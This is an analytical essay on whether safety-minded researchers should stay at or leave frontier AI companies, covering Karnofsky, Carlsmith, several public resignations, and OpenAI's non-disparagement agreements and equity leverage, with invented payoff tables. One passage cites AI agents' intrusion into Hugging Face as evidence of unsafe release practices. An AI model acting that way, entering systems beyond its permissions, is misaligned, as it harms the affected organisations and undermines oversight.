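Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, has made a broader case for working at a leading developer. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, he said that such a company can make safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. He also said that if being responsible helps the company recruit, rivals have to compete on responsibility too, and that the company can tell the world how its own models behave, whatever other companies do. He pointed out that he was not neutral, since he works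 for Anthropic and is married to its president.

Karnofsky also rejected the idea that the AI race is a coordination problem, in which everyone would like to slow down but nobody wants to do it alone. He thinks too many competitors don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. Even if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect only a slight slowdown, because others would take over the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome a slower pace, but thinks getting it this way would leave the world worse off overall. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that restraint might have achieved more around 2019, when there were fewer companies and their leaders were more anxious. Karnofsky partly agreed, but doubted people would have made much use of the extra time.

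The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he agreed with much of what the company's critics believe. He puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in the double digits. He thinks that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in such a disaster, that no company has an adequate plan for preventing it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks the only good reason to try to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is that somebody else may build it anyway.

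Carlsmith decided to join Anthropic because he thought his own work there might do good. He believes, without much confidence, that the company as a whole does more good than harm, but he does not think his decision depends on this. A person can reduce the danger while working for an organisation that increases it. Before he started, he published his disagreements with Anthropic so that he would not seem to endorse everything it does. He also agreed with the company beforehand that it would have to approve only what he wrote about his work there. He could write freely about AI in general as long as he made clear that he was speaking for himself.

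### The case for leaving

One reader of Carlsmith's post called it a full justification for not working at Anthropic. The reader said Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative: opposing the company from outside, for instance by working towards an international treaty to restrain all developers. Carlsmith had written that he supports such restraint, but he thinks insiders can promote it too, by getting their company to share evidence of danger and back regulation.

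The most direct argument for leaving is that employees help to build the thing they fear. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, updated 2024) estimates that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies, including sales and fundraising as well as research, speed up progress towards very powerful AI, which leaves less time to deal with the dangers. Safety research can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of such research reduces risk on balance, but acknowledges that people disagree about which research does.

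Working at a company can also make it look more respectable. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post, includes a critic's complaint to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety without warning applicants about OpenAI's risky past behaviour. The critic said that OpenAI's push for larger models had led Google and others to copy it, that Anthropic seemed to be going the same way, and that safety advisers should not support such companies by default. Thomson's colleagues had also made a policy they doubted look more respectable, though they had been ordered to.

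Another argument is that if one company doesn't build advanced AI, someone worse will. People at every company can use this argument. A researcher at OpenAI can point to a less cautious American rival, the rival's staff can point to China, and Chinese researchers can point back at OpenAI. If they all find the argument convincing, they all race, and each can correctly say that the others are racing too.

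Karnofsky replies that some competitors would race whatever anyone else did, so one company stopping would not stop the others. But this doesn't show that the company has no effect on how fast they go, or that it is any better than whoever would replace it. The company has to prove the second point by its conduct. 80,000 Hours offers some evidence in Anthropic's favour: its 2023 policy linking stricter safeguards to more capable models seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own versions. But these policies are voluntary, and Carlsmith, before joining Anthropic, thought that companies' power to revise them limited how far they could be relied on.

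People who leave also have more places to go than they once did. Thomson thought American officials were reluctant to resign partly because, unlike British ministers, they had no seat in parliament to return to. A worried AI researcher can now move to a government institute, a university or a non-profit group that tests models. She would probably lose access to the company's unreleased models, but she could do related work, and in some of these jobs she could criticise her old employer more freely.

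### Would somebody else do the job anyway?

An employee may say that the company will build powerful AI with or without her, but that its safety work would suffer if she left. She is assuming that the people who make its models more capable are easy to replace and that she is not. She could be right. Many safety jobs are hard to fill because they need years of experience and a good understanding of the risks, and a company that has lost interest in safety may not try to fill them.

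The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for people who make the models more capable. 80,000 Hours argues that a company hires someone because it expects her to do the job better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that AI companies are short of talented people, so each one who joins increases how much work they get done. Many people would also think it wrong to do something harmful themselves, even if someone else were certain to do it instead.

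One anonymous adviser quoted in the guide was less worried, reasoning that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the field's efforts by only 1/6,000 and might learn things that were valuable for safety. That fraction seems too small, because most people who publish at a conference are not training the most capable models. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule out this kind of reasoning but is wary of it, because people can use it to justify unethical acts.

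The employee's job therefore matters more than how worried she is. Someone who protects a company's models from theft has a good reason to stay, and 80,000 Hours guesses that such work is useful no matter how irresponsible the company is. Someone who designs larger training runs has a much weaker reason, even if she speaks up for safety in casual conversation. 80,000 Hours also advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture.

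### What an insider can stop

Shlegeris's ten people can't halt or delay anything, including training runs and releases, and they keep their jobs by not getting in the way. Their value depends on how much they can do without anyone else's cooperation.

Several readers of *Ten people on the inside* thought a company would let the ten employees it describes do very little. One, drawing partly on experience at Google, wrote that almost every useful safety measure affects other people's work, since even asking colleagues for information takes up their time. This reader thought the ten might get 0.3% of the company's computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but could still use it for work that held no one up, such as checking records of what AI systems had already done inside the company. Other readers worried that the company might separate its teams so that the ten never saw the riskiest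 projects, or might stop hiring people like them.

OpenAI's superalignment team had more authority than the ten would have, and still ran into trouble. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and OpenAI had publicly promised 20% of its computing power to this kind of work. Several senior members resigned in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. The company later said the promise had covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Even if so, the public promise did not get the team what it thought it needed.

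Carlsmith is wary of plans that depend on Anthropic doing the right thing when it would be very expensive. This is a problem for Hirschman's argument, because doing the right thing is likely to be very expensive at the decisive moment. A company may pay for a monitoring system and still refuse to hold back a model that would earn it billions. An employee who stays to build the monitoring system can see whether it works, but one who stays to stop a dangerous release is relying on influence that she may never have tested on such a costly decision.

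A campaign Karnofsky described to 80,000 Hours suggests that outsiders can have influence too. Animal welfare groups asked food companies to pledge to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed after small protests because the change was fairly cheap and they disliked the bad publicity. He thinks something similar could work in AI if people first identify cheap ways to reduce risk. Insiders may be better at finding them.

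### Deciding in advance when to leave

Hirschman's justification for staying requires people to speak up at the decisive moment, which they may not recognise when it comes. A company is more likely to create the danger in small steps, such as shortening one test and then releasing a slightly riskier model, than to decide on it in a single meeting. Each step may seem too small to resign over, so an employee who saves her influence for something bigger could wait years without using it.

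One remedy is to set a condition for leaving before the pressure begins. Carlsmith had said that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, and in the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers asked him what would make that right. One of them quoted Karnofsky's answer to a similar question, about what he would do if he ran an AI company. He would stop if an AI system could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less certain cases, his decision would depend on what stopping could achieve. Announcing a stop might persuade governments to act, or rivals might laugh at it and carry on, so he didn't think he could "draw a line in the sand" at a particular test result.

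He has a point about test results, since a very capable model might be safe if the company understood it well enough. But the cases people face will probably be uncertain, and an employee who must first predict how the world will react can always decide that the time is not yet right, which is close to the trap Thomson described.

She may do better with conditions about her own position or the company's conduct, which are easier to check. Carlsmith, for example, decided he would take it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do roughly the amount and type of public writing he wanted. Another employee might decide to resign if the company released a model against the advice of its own safety team, or if she went a year without changing a single decision. The last condition would guard against the mistake Hirschman saw in the Vietnam officials, because it would make her look for evidence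 of her influence.

Such conditions can still fail if her judgement changes along with her surroundings. Carlsmith recognised this danger but did not want to rule out learning from his new colleagues. He also decided to accept equity for the time being, though he knew it gave him a financial interest in the company's success. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion believed that equity had little effect on his decisions, and that his social circle and his wish to keep a stable, high-status job affected him more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. A third thought holding equity had one advantage, because colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who would also lose money if they heeded it.

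80,000 Hours advises people who take these jobs to be ready to quit. They should keep enough savings to leave, and have friends whose incomes don't depend on the company. An employee could also write down her condition for leaving and give it to one of those friends, who would notice if she later changed it.

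## Why do some people leave quietly and others loudly?

Hirschman's argument about public evils implies that people who resign over one should keep opposing it from outside, since they will still suffer from it. He noticed that officials who left a government over a policy they thought disastrous often didn't do this, and instead presented their departure as a private decision, like changing brands of soap. A shopper owes nobody an explanation for changing soap, because only she was using it, but an official who thinks his government is heading for a needless war and says he is leaving to see more of his family is withholding something that everyone else has reason to know.

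A worried employee who decides to leave an AI developer must also choose whether to speak publicly. Some say nothing, some write essays for national newspapers, and others stay silent for months before speaking.

### Five departures

William Saunders left OpenAI quietly but later criticised it in public. He resigned from its superalignment team in February 2024 and mentioned this on the forum LessWrong without giving a reason. When someone asked for one, he answered "no comment". That June he signed an open letter asking that AI employees be free to raise concerns about risk. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work). He also said that for long periods hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its security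 and stolen its most advanced models.

Jan Leike, who co-led the same team, at first announced only that he had resigned, then within days posted a long explanation on X. Steven Adler, who had led safety work on OpenAI's product launches, left late in 2024 but did not announce it until 27 January 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*).

Two more people left on Monday 9 February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted his farewell letter to colleagues, which Hawley (2026) printed in full in *A 'World in Peril'*. Zoë Hitzig had spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She explained her resignation that Wednesday in a New York Times essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, which DT Next reprinted.

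| Departure | Stated reason | Specific conduct named? | Remedy asked for | Employer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders, OpenAI, February 2024 | None at first; later, lost faith in its decisions about AGI | Not at first; later, weak security against theft of models | None at first; later, freedom for staff to raise concerns | Nothing to answer when he left |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Long disagreement over "core priorities" | Partly: his team was "struggling for compute" (computing power) | Much more work on safety, security and monitoring | Chief executive Sam Altman agreed there was a lot more to do |
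| Adler, OpenAI, public January 2025 | "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development" | No: he criticised the race between all the labs | Candour from labs about the "real safety regs" needed | None reported |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril"; values are hard to act on | No | None | Thanked him; said he had not been head of safety |
| Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | "deep reservations about OpenAI's strategy" | Yes: advertising in ChatGPT | Subsidies from business customers, or independent control of users' data | No immediate comment; it had already defended the ads |

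Sharma's letter barely counts as a loud exit. He praised Anthropic's "willingness to make difficult decisions", and his one criticism was that people there constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most. He said much the same about himself and about society. The letter doesn't make clear what he thought Anthropic should do differently. CNN called it cryptic, though he had written it for colleagues, who may have understood it better.

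Hitzig was far more specific. She feared that OpenAI would come to depend on advertising money and break its own rules, which said that ads would be clearly labeled and would not influence ChatGPT's answers. She expected the first ads to follow those rules, and she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She wrote that Facebook had once promised users a vote on policy changes and then abolished the votes. Anyone can check her prediction by watching what OpenAI does. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* contrasted her complaint with Sharma's vague one.

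She could, however, describe what she objected to in detail without revealing a secret, because anyone with a free ChatGPT account might soon see it. A researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement may have to choose between saying something vague and saying nothing, so a vague statement may have better evidence behind it than a precise one.

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 of its launches. In The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing products, looking for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. He too relied on a public event, citing the agents' intrusion into Hugging Face as part of his evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work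 with the rigour of a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Some people who leave also warn loudly about AI without criticizing their employer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers, but he said Google had acted very responsibly. Adler's announcement likewise did not accuse OpenAI of anything in particular. He argued that even a lab that wanted to be careful would have to hurry because others could cut corners. On the day Adler posted it, Altman responded to a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. Adler was more specific in October 2025, when he wrote a newspaper essay attacking OpenAI's plan to allow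 erotica in ChatGPT.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Someone who has decided to leave will lose her salary and unvested equity whether or not she speaks, so only the extra losses from speaking should affect her choice between leaving quietly and leaving loudly. In the invented payoff example, going public was worth 5 to the employee before subtracting those extra losses, so leaving quietly would have been better for her if they had exceeded 5.

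Legal costs can also keep people quiet. A former employee who thinks a court would side with her still has to pay a lawyer, and the company can afford a longer case than she can. OpenAI's exit agreements once forbade all criticism of the company, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign one in 2024, expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI began releasing former staff from these agreements that May, a few weeks before Saunders signed the open letter. He may have stayed silent until then more because of the legal risk than because he was reluctant to speak.

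Unsold equity gives a departing employee a reason to wait before criticizing the company, even if she has signed no agreement to keep quiet. Suppose she holds vested shares worth $3 million in a private company and hopes to sell them in its next tender offer. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that criticism would make them unsellable, speaking out costs her $300,000 on average. A successful warning could also lower the share price. Neither risk affects her once she has sold, so she might leave in March, say nothing, and publish her objections after a sale in October.

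An employee who quits also needs another job. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and a manager at one of them might wonder whether someone who denounced her last employer would do the same to the next. It is hard to find out how often managers reject people for this reason, since few would admit it, but the fear of rejection alone could keep a young engineer quiet.

Friendship can matter as much as money in whether people leave quietly. Someone who leaves and calls the company reckless is also accusing the people who still work there, and some of them may be housemates or closest friends. Leike wrote "I love my team" in the middle of his criticism, which did not mention Altman, and he appealed to those staying to change the company's culture.

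Ilya Sutskever, who ran the superalignment team with Leike and resigned in the same week, behaved very differently. He had co-founded OpenAI and officiated at the wedding of another co-founder, Greg Brockman. His farewell message said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". By January 2025 he had still not publicly criticised the company's approach to safety, according to Nolan, although he reportedly helped to drive Altman's brief removal in 2023. His farewell may have been sincere. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's directors, he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The memo came out later through a lawsuit, and might otherwise never have become public.

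Some people keep quiet to keep their influence. A researcher who leaves on good terms can still have lunch with the head of safety, comment on a draft policy and hear which projects are going badly. This may do more good than a day of press coverage. But she also risks the trap that Thomson described among officials who stayed in government, because she can always save her criticism for a more important occasion. If former colleagues stop taking her advice, she may be slow to notice, since they have good reason to stay polite.

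### What makes people speak

An exit is loud only if many people notice it. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, and Sharma's drew about a million in its first 48 hours (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*). Jacob Coxon's resignation post from Anthropic passed 100 million within days in September 2026. View counts overstate readership because they include repeat views and people who scroll past, but the difference is still very large.

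Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Hinton left Google about five months after ChatGPT launched, when most people were still marvelling at it. By September 2026 a large majority of Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, and politicians were ready to take up a complaint about AI companies. He also suggests that posts can spread because they are already spreading, whether or not they are true. Coxon's huge audience therefore doesn't make his warning more credible than Hinton's, but it makes speaking out more attractive to the next person who leaves, though she can't count on the same response. Sharma's post came only seven months before Coxon's.

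Hitzig could be surer of attention because she wrote for a newspaper in a week when people were already arguing about ads in chatbots. OpenAI had begun testing them in ChatGPT on the day she resigned, and the weekend before, during the Super Bowl, Anthropic had mocked the idea, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI also had an answer ready, having told reporters that advertising would support wider access to ChatGPT's more powerful features, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

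People are also more likely to speak if they expect colleagues to confirm what they say. A company can make a lone critic look badly informed or unimportant. After Sharma left, Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards. This was true, but it made his warning sound less weighty. Coxon fared better because Hubinger and another Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, backed him. Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Leike also had some support, since another member of his team gave a reporter a similar account.

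Before speaking out, an employee can't easily find out who would support her. If she asks around, a manager may hear of it, and a friend who agrees with her in private may say nothing in public. A senior person has an advantage because she knows more people and has seen more of what happened. Fear of standing alone probably silences junior staff more often than it does senior people like Leike.

### Where is the backbench?

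Hirschman, like Thomson, thought that American officials resigned quietly partly because they had no seat in a legislature to return to. A British minister who resigns keeps his seat in Parliament and can attack the government's policy from the backbenches. Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband later found that the British were much more likely than Americans to protest publicly when they resigned.

Robin Cook used the backbench in this way in March 2003, when he resigned from the British cabinet over the coming invasion of Iraq and explained his reasons to the House of Commons that evening. He still had a salary and a platform, and nobody could sue him for what he said in the chamber. He could also vote against the war the next day, though Parliament approved it.

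No institution gives a former AI researcher all of this. Universities come closest for some people. Hitzig was a junior fellow at the Harvard Society of Fellows when her essay appeared, and Hinton was 75 and had had a long academic career. Neither needed another job at an AI company. But a university post usually depends on a record of published research, which many engineers don't have. Some academics also need money or computing power from the companies they might want to criticise.

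Where an employee plans to work next may affect what she says when she leaves. Non-profit organisations hire people for their concern about AI, so a public objection may even help an applicant. But some non-profits test a company's unreleased models or inspect its safety systems, and the company can usually refuse them access. These groups might prefer a discreet new colleague to one who has just called the company reckless on television. A group that campaigns for stricter laws has less to lose.

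Newspapers and magazines reward candour more directly. They gave Hitzig and Robinson space to make a detailed argument, and their editors had good reason to want a definite accusation. But writing for them doesn't usually provide a living, and they soon move on to another story, whereas a backbencher can raise the same complaint every week for years.

Rival companies can also hire critics. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of leaving OpenAI. He was free to criticise his old employer, but he now had a new one. OpenAI's defenders could also reply that a critic who works for a competitor has an interest in the quarrel. Dylan Scandinaro moved in the other direction, leaving Anthropic in early February 2026 to become OpenAI's head of preparedness. According to Hawley, he announced the move with a warning of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, but he evidently thought OpenAI was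 a good place to work on preventing it.

A researcher who has left an AI company has no vote like Cook's, even if she has a secure post and a newspaper column. She can only try to persuade people who do have a vote, such as legislators, directors or former colleagues. The minister still has a formal say in the decision he resigned over, so he has more reason to make his objections public. If AI researchers had something similar, perhaps a right to put their case to the company's board after leaving, more of them might think it worth speaking out.

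### The departures nobody hears about

Most of what the public knows about safety-motivated resignations comes from people who chose to talk about them, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common such resignations are. Two of Sharma's colleagues, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, also left Anthropic in early 2026 and said only that they wanted to "start something new", which may have been their whole reason. In the week Sharma left, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, resigned with farewells that Tech Brew's *One exit after another* called amicable-sounding. Musk said that a reorganisation had required parting with some people. Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether any of the four was worried about safety.

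Suppose 100 people leave each of two AI developers in a year. At the first, 20 leave over safety and one in ten of them says so publicly. At the second, four leave over safety and half of them say so. The public sees two such exits from each company, although five times as many people left the first over safety. A company whose critics are afraid to speak may therefore look better than one that lets them talk, even if more people leave it over safety.

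Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If loud exits from a company double, twice as many people may be leaving over safety, or the same number may be leaving but finding it easier to speak. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism in 2024, and the audience for warnings about AI had grown by 2026. Either change could lead to more public resignations even if the company's conduct stayed the same.

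The people who speak out are also unlikely to be typical of those who leave over safety. They probably have more savings, better-known names and another job to go to. Their complaints may be unrepresentative too, since it is easier to talk about advertising in ChatGPT than about a secret security failure. Some may also overstate how much principle drove them to leave. An engineer who leaves partly because she missed a promotion and partly because she fears the next model may mention only her fear.

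People sometimes also take silence as a sign of dissent. When Leike had announced only that he had resigned, some observers argued that the lack of a friendly farewell showed how worried he was. His later statement suggests that they were partly right, but the same reasoning would wrongly count people who simply dislike writing goodbye messages as dissenters.

A better estimate would require asking everyone who left, including those who gave no reason. Companies can do this in exit interviews, but a departing employee who hopes for a reference or a place in a tender offer has reason to be tactful, and the company has little reason to publish the answers. An outside organisation could ask the same people confidentially two years later, when more of them would have sold their shares and settled into other jobs. It would first have to find them, and AI companies don't publish lists of their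 safety staff. Franck and Weisband could work from a complete list because governments publish the names of people who hold high office.

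## How did exit agreements and equity put a price on criticism?

OpenAI asked many departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and warned that they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Those who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so until May 2024 outsiders could not see this reason for silence.

The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) exposed the arrangement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May, the week Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week, but the dispute continued over who had known about it and over former employees' right to sell their shares.

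### What leavers had to sign

The ban on criticism lasted for life. In passages that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Piper wrote that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was poor might have counted as a breach.

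The threat rested on documents employees had signed when they joined, which required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their equity, which OpenAI called "units". A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so even a careful reader might have seen nothing alarming. The document OpenAI gave people when they resigned was much longer, and it also banned them from criticizing the company and required them to keep the agreement secret.

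Some outside observers thought a departing employee could have met the condition by having her own lawyer draft an ordinary release. That might have worked, but it would have taken time. In two cases that Vox reviewed for Piper's second report, OpenAI's exit papers expired after seven days, although the onboarding papers allowed 60. OpenAI told one employee who asked for another week that it required a signature within seven days, and told another who wanted two more weeks that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in and signed.

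OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity and assumed they owned it once it had vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

The secrecy made the rest of the agreement more effective. Outsiders could not tell a contented former employee from one who had promised not to criticize the company. Employees considering resigning could not learn the terms from people who had already left, or prepare for them by saving money and finding a lawyer.

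### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He would not sign the exit agreement, even though he risked losing equity that TIME valued at about $2 million.

Kokotajlo gave his own account on LessWrong, where a user, simeon_c, had asked whether charitable funders could make up some of his loss. He said the equity was hard to value but would probably have been about 85% of his family's wealth. If both figures are right, the family's other assets were worth roughly $350,000. He had wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI later, though he did not yet know what he would say and was a little scared of media attention. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

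Other users discussed whether this had been a good use of $2 million, assuming Kokotajlo would otherwise have given the money away. One thought it clearly was, because people who have signed non-disparagement agreements should not hold leading positions in AI safety, particularly in policy, and Kokotajlo might well hold such a position. Another suggested that funders should pay for a lawsuit instead of compensating individuals. This user argued that a court ruling against OpenAI would help every former employee, including those who never heard about a compensation fund, and would not let the company keep the money.

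### Who knew about the threat?

Sam Altman responded on 18 May, the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He apologised for the provision and said he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

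Four days later Vox published documents that complicated these apologies. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel, had signed a separation letter that required the recipient to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

Altman had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that held the staff's equity. Under those papers, departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested units. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide which employees could sell in a tender offer.

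Gizmodo took the incorporation papers Altman signed as a sign that he knew about the clauses. He may not have read every clause, since chief executives sign long documents that lawyers prepare for them. Kwon is less likely to have missed the condition, because his own letter stated it plainly. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, the company did not answer directly.

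Some former staff did not believe Altman. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. The declaration supported a brief by 12 former OpenAI employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Markov works for a competitor, and his accusation is stronger evidence of how badly the affair damaged trust than of what Altman had read in 2023.

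### Permission to sell

One former employee turned down the first agreement OpenAI sent him and consulted a lawyer. The company then stopped saying it might cancel his units and instead told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers or any other sale it arranged. Without those sales, he might have had to wait years to get any money for his units. OpenAI could have excluded every critic from sales in this way and still truthfully said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

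The company also treated former staff less well when it let people sell their equity. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described three tender offers the company had held since 2021. In at least two of them, current staff could sell up to $10 million of equity and former staff only $2 million. Former staff also usually had to wait months longer to sell. Under those limits, an employee with $6 million of equity could sell all of it, but if she had resigned first, she would have to leave $4 million in the company until its managers let her sell more.

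People who had gone to competitors could not join the ordinary tender offers and had to sell separately, to OpenAI or to investors it had approved. OpenAI's documents also allowed it to buy out any former employee at "fair market value". This worried staff because, when they received their grants, they had sent the US tax authorities forms valuing them at $0.

OpenAI told CNBC it had never cancelled vested equity or forced anyone to sell it for nothing. It also said all eligible current and former staff had been able to sell at the same price, whatever they had signed when they left. This may be true, but the company decided who was eligible, so it could still prevent someone from selling.

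The threat to departing employees also provoked dissent among current ones. An employee who resigned in early June wrote Altman a message that colleagues could read on the company's internal messaging system. He asked how Altman expected people to trust him to develop AGI safely when OpenAI had failed at the "much more basic task" of not threatening its departing staff.

### What OpenAI withdrew

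On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from it. The exception was for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. People who negotiated their own departures are the most likely to have such terms, so the exception may have covered some senior staff who knew a great deal.

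The letter left open who could sell their shares. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported a month later that OpenAI would give current and former staff the same sales limit and let former staff at competitors sell on the same terms as others who had left. OpenAI also promised not to force anyone to sell at fair market value. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

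This priority mattered in the next sale, in December 2024. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 400 people could sell up to $10 million each to the Japanese investor SoftBank. They held $2 billion of eligible shares, but SoftBank was buying only $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell, the former employees would have borne the whole shortfall, though OpenAI guaranteed that each could sell at least $2 million. The rules no longer excluded competitors, so even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI in 2021 to co-found it, seemed to qualify.

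Former staff were again included in August 2025, when OpenAI employees planned to sell about $6 billion of shares (Clark, 2025, *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*).

No known case contradicts OpenAI's statement that it never took anyone's vested equity. According to the company, even Kokotajlo kept the units he had expected to lose. But most people had signed, so OpenAI had hardly any refusals to punish. The threat of losing equity could still have kept many people quiet.

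### Penalties for leaving, speaking and selling

Equity can penalise a critic in three ways. Losing unvested equity makes it more expensive for her to leave, whether or not she then speaks. A threat to her vested equity makes it more expensive to speak after leaving. The company's control over tender offers gives it leverage over her until she sells, even if nobody ever mentions it.

In the invented payoff example, the employee's best option was a loud exit, worth 1. Suppose speaking after she leaves now carries a penalty of 6, so a loud exit is worth −5. The table shows the effect on her and on a colleague who finds staying more unpleasant, with a discomfort of 6 instead of 4.

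| Option | Discomfort 4, no penalty | Discomfort 4, penalty 6 | Discomfort 6, no penalty | Discomfort 6, penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue inside | −2 | **−2** | −4 | −4 |
| Stay silent | −4 | −4 | −6 | −6 |
| Leave quietly | −3 | −3 | −3 | **−3** |
| Leave loudly | **1** | −5 | **1** | −5 |

Both employees would resign and go public without the penalty, but with it the first stays to argue and the second leaves quietly. A smaller penalty would have been enough, since anything above 3 deters the first employee and anything above 4 deters the second.

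The threat imposes this cost even if the company never carries it out, since a one in ten chance of losing equity worth 60 to an employee is an expected loss of 6. Vague powers can therefore be as intimidating as definite ones. Former OpenAI staff told Vox they were still nervous after Altman's apology because the incorporation papers gave the company so many other ways to retaliate.

A penalty for leaving would instead encourage critics to stay. If the same employee also stood to lose 6 in unvested equity by leaving, the value to her of a quiet exit would fall to −9 and that of a loud one to −5, so she and her colleague would both stay and argue. The company would then face more internal complaints. A penalty for speaking lets a critic leave and only discourages her from explaining why, which may suit managers who are tired of hearing from her.

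Before the penalty was added to the example, the employee could also argue for a few months and then leave loudly if she failed, a plan worth 1.96 to her. With the penalty, her best course after failing is to leave quietly, and the plan is worth −1.88. That is still slightly better than arguing indefinitely, at −2. If she follows this plan, her managers hear her objection for a few months, but people outside the company never hear it.

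#### The threat to leave

Hirschman argued that when members would lose a lot by leaving, they are also less likely to threaten to leave. He did not separate what they lose by leaving from what they lose by speaking out afterwards.

OpenAI's exit agreements seem to have weakened some employees' threats to resign more than others'. An engineer who was hard to replace could still threaten to resign, because the company would lose her work whether or not she signed. A safety researcher whose work mattered less to managers had a weaker position. Her strongest threat was to publish her reasons for leaving, and that threat was believable only if she was prepared to risk her equity.

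This can also make arguing inside less useful. The employee in the example had a 4% chance of changing the company's mind. If that chance depended partly on managers' fear that she would resign publicly, it might fall to 1% once they knew she couldn't afford to. Arguing inside would then be worth −5, and she too would leave quietly. A penalty for speaking outside could therefore remove much of the dissent inside the company.

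Before May 2024, many of OpenAI's staff did not know what they would have to sign when they left. The penalty could not deter employees who had never heard of it from threatening to go public, and managers who had not read the exit papers could not have taken such threats less seriously because of it. The agreements must have silenced people mainly in the weeks after they resigned. Everyone still at the company learned about the penalty from Piper's report, and if OpenAI had then kept the policy, it might have deterred a lot more internal criticism.

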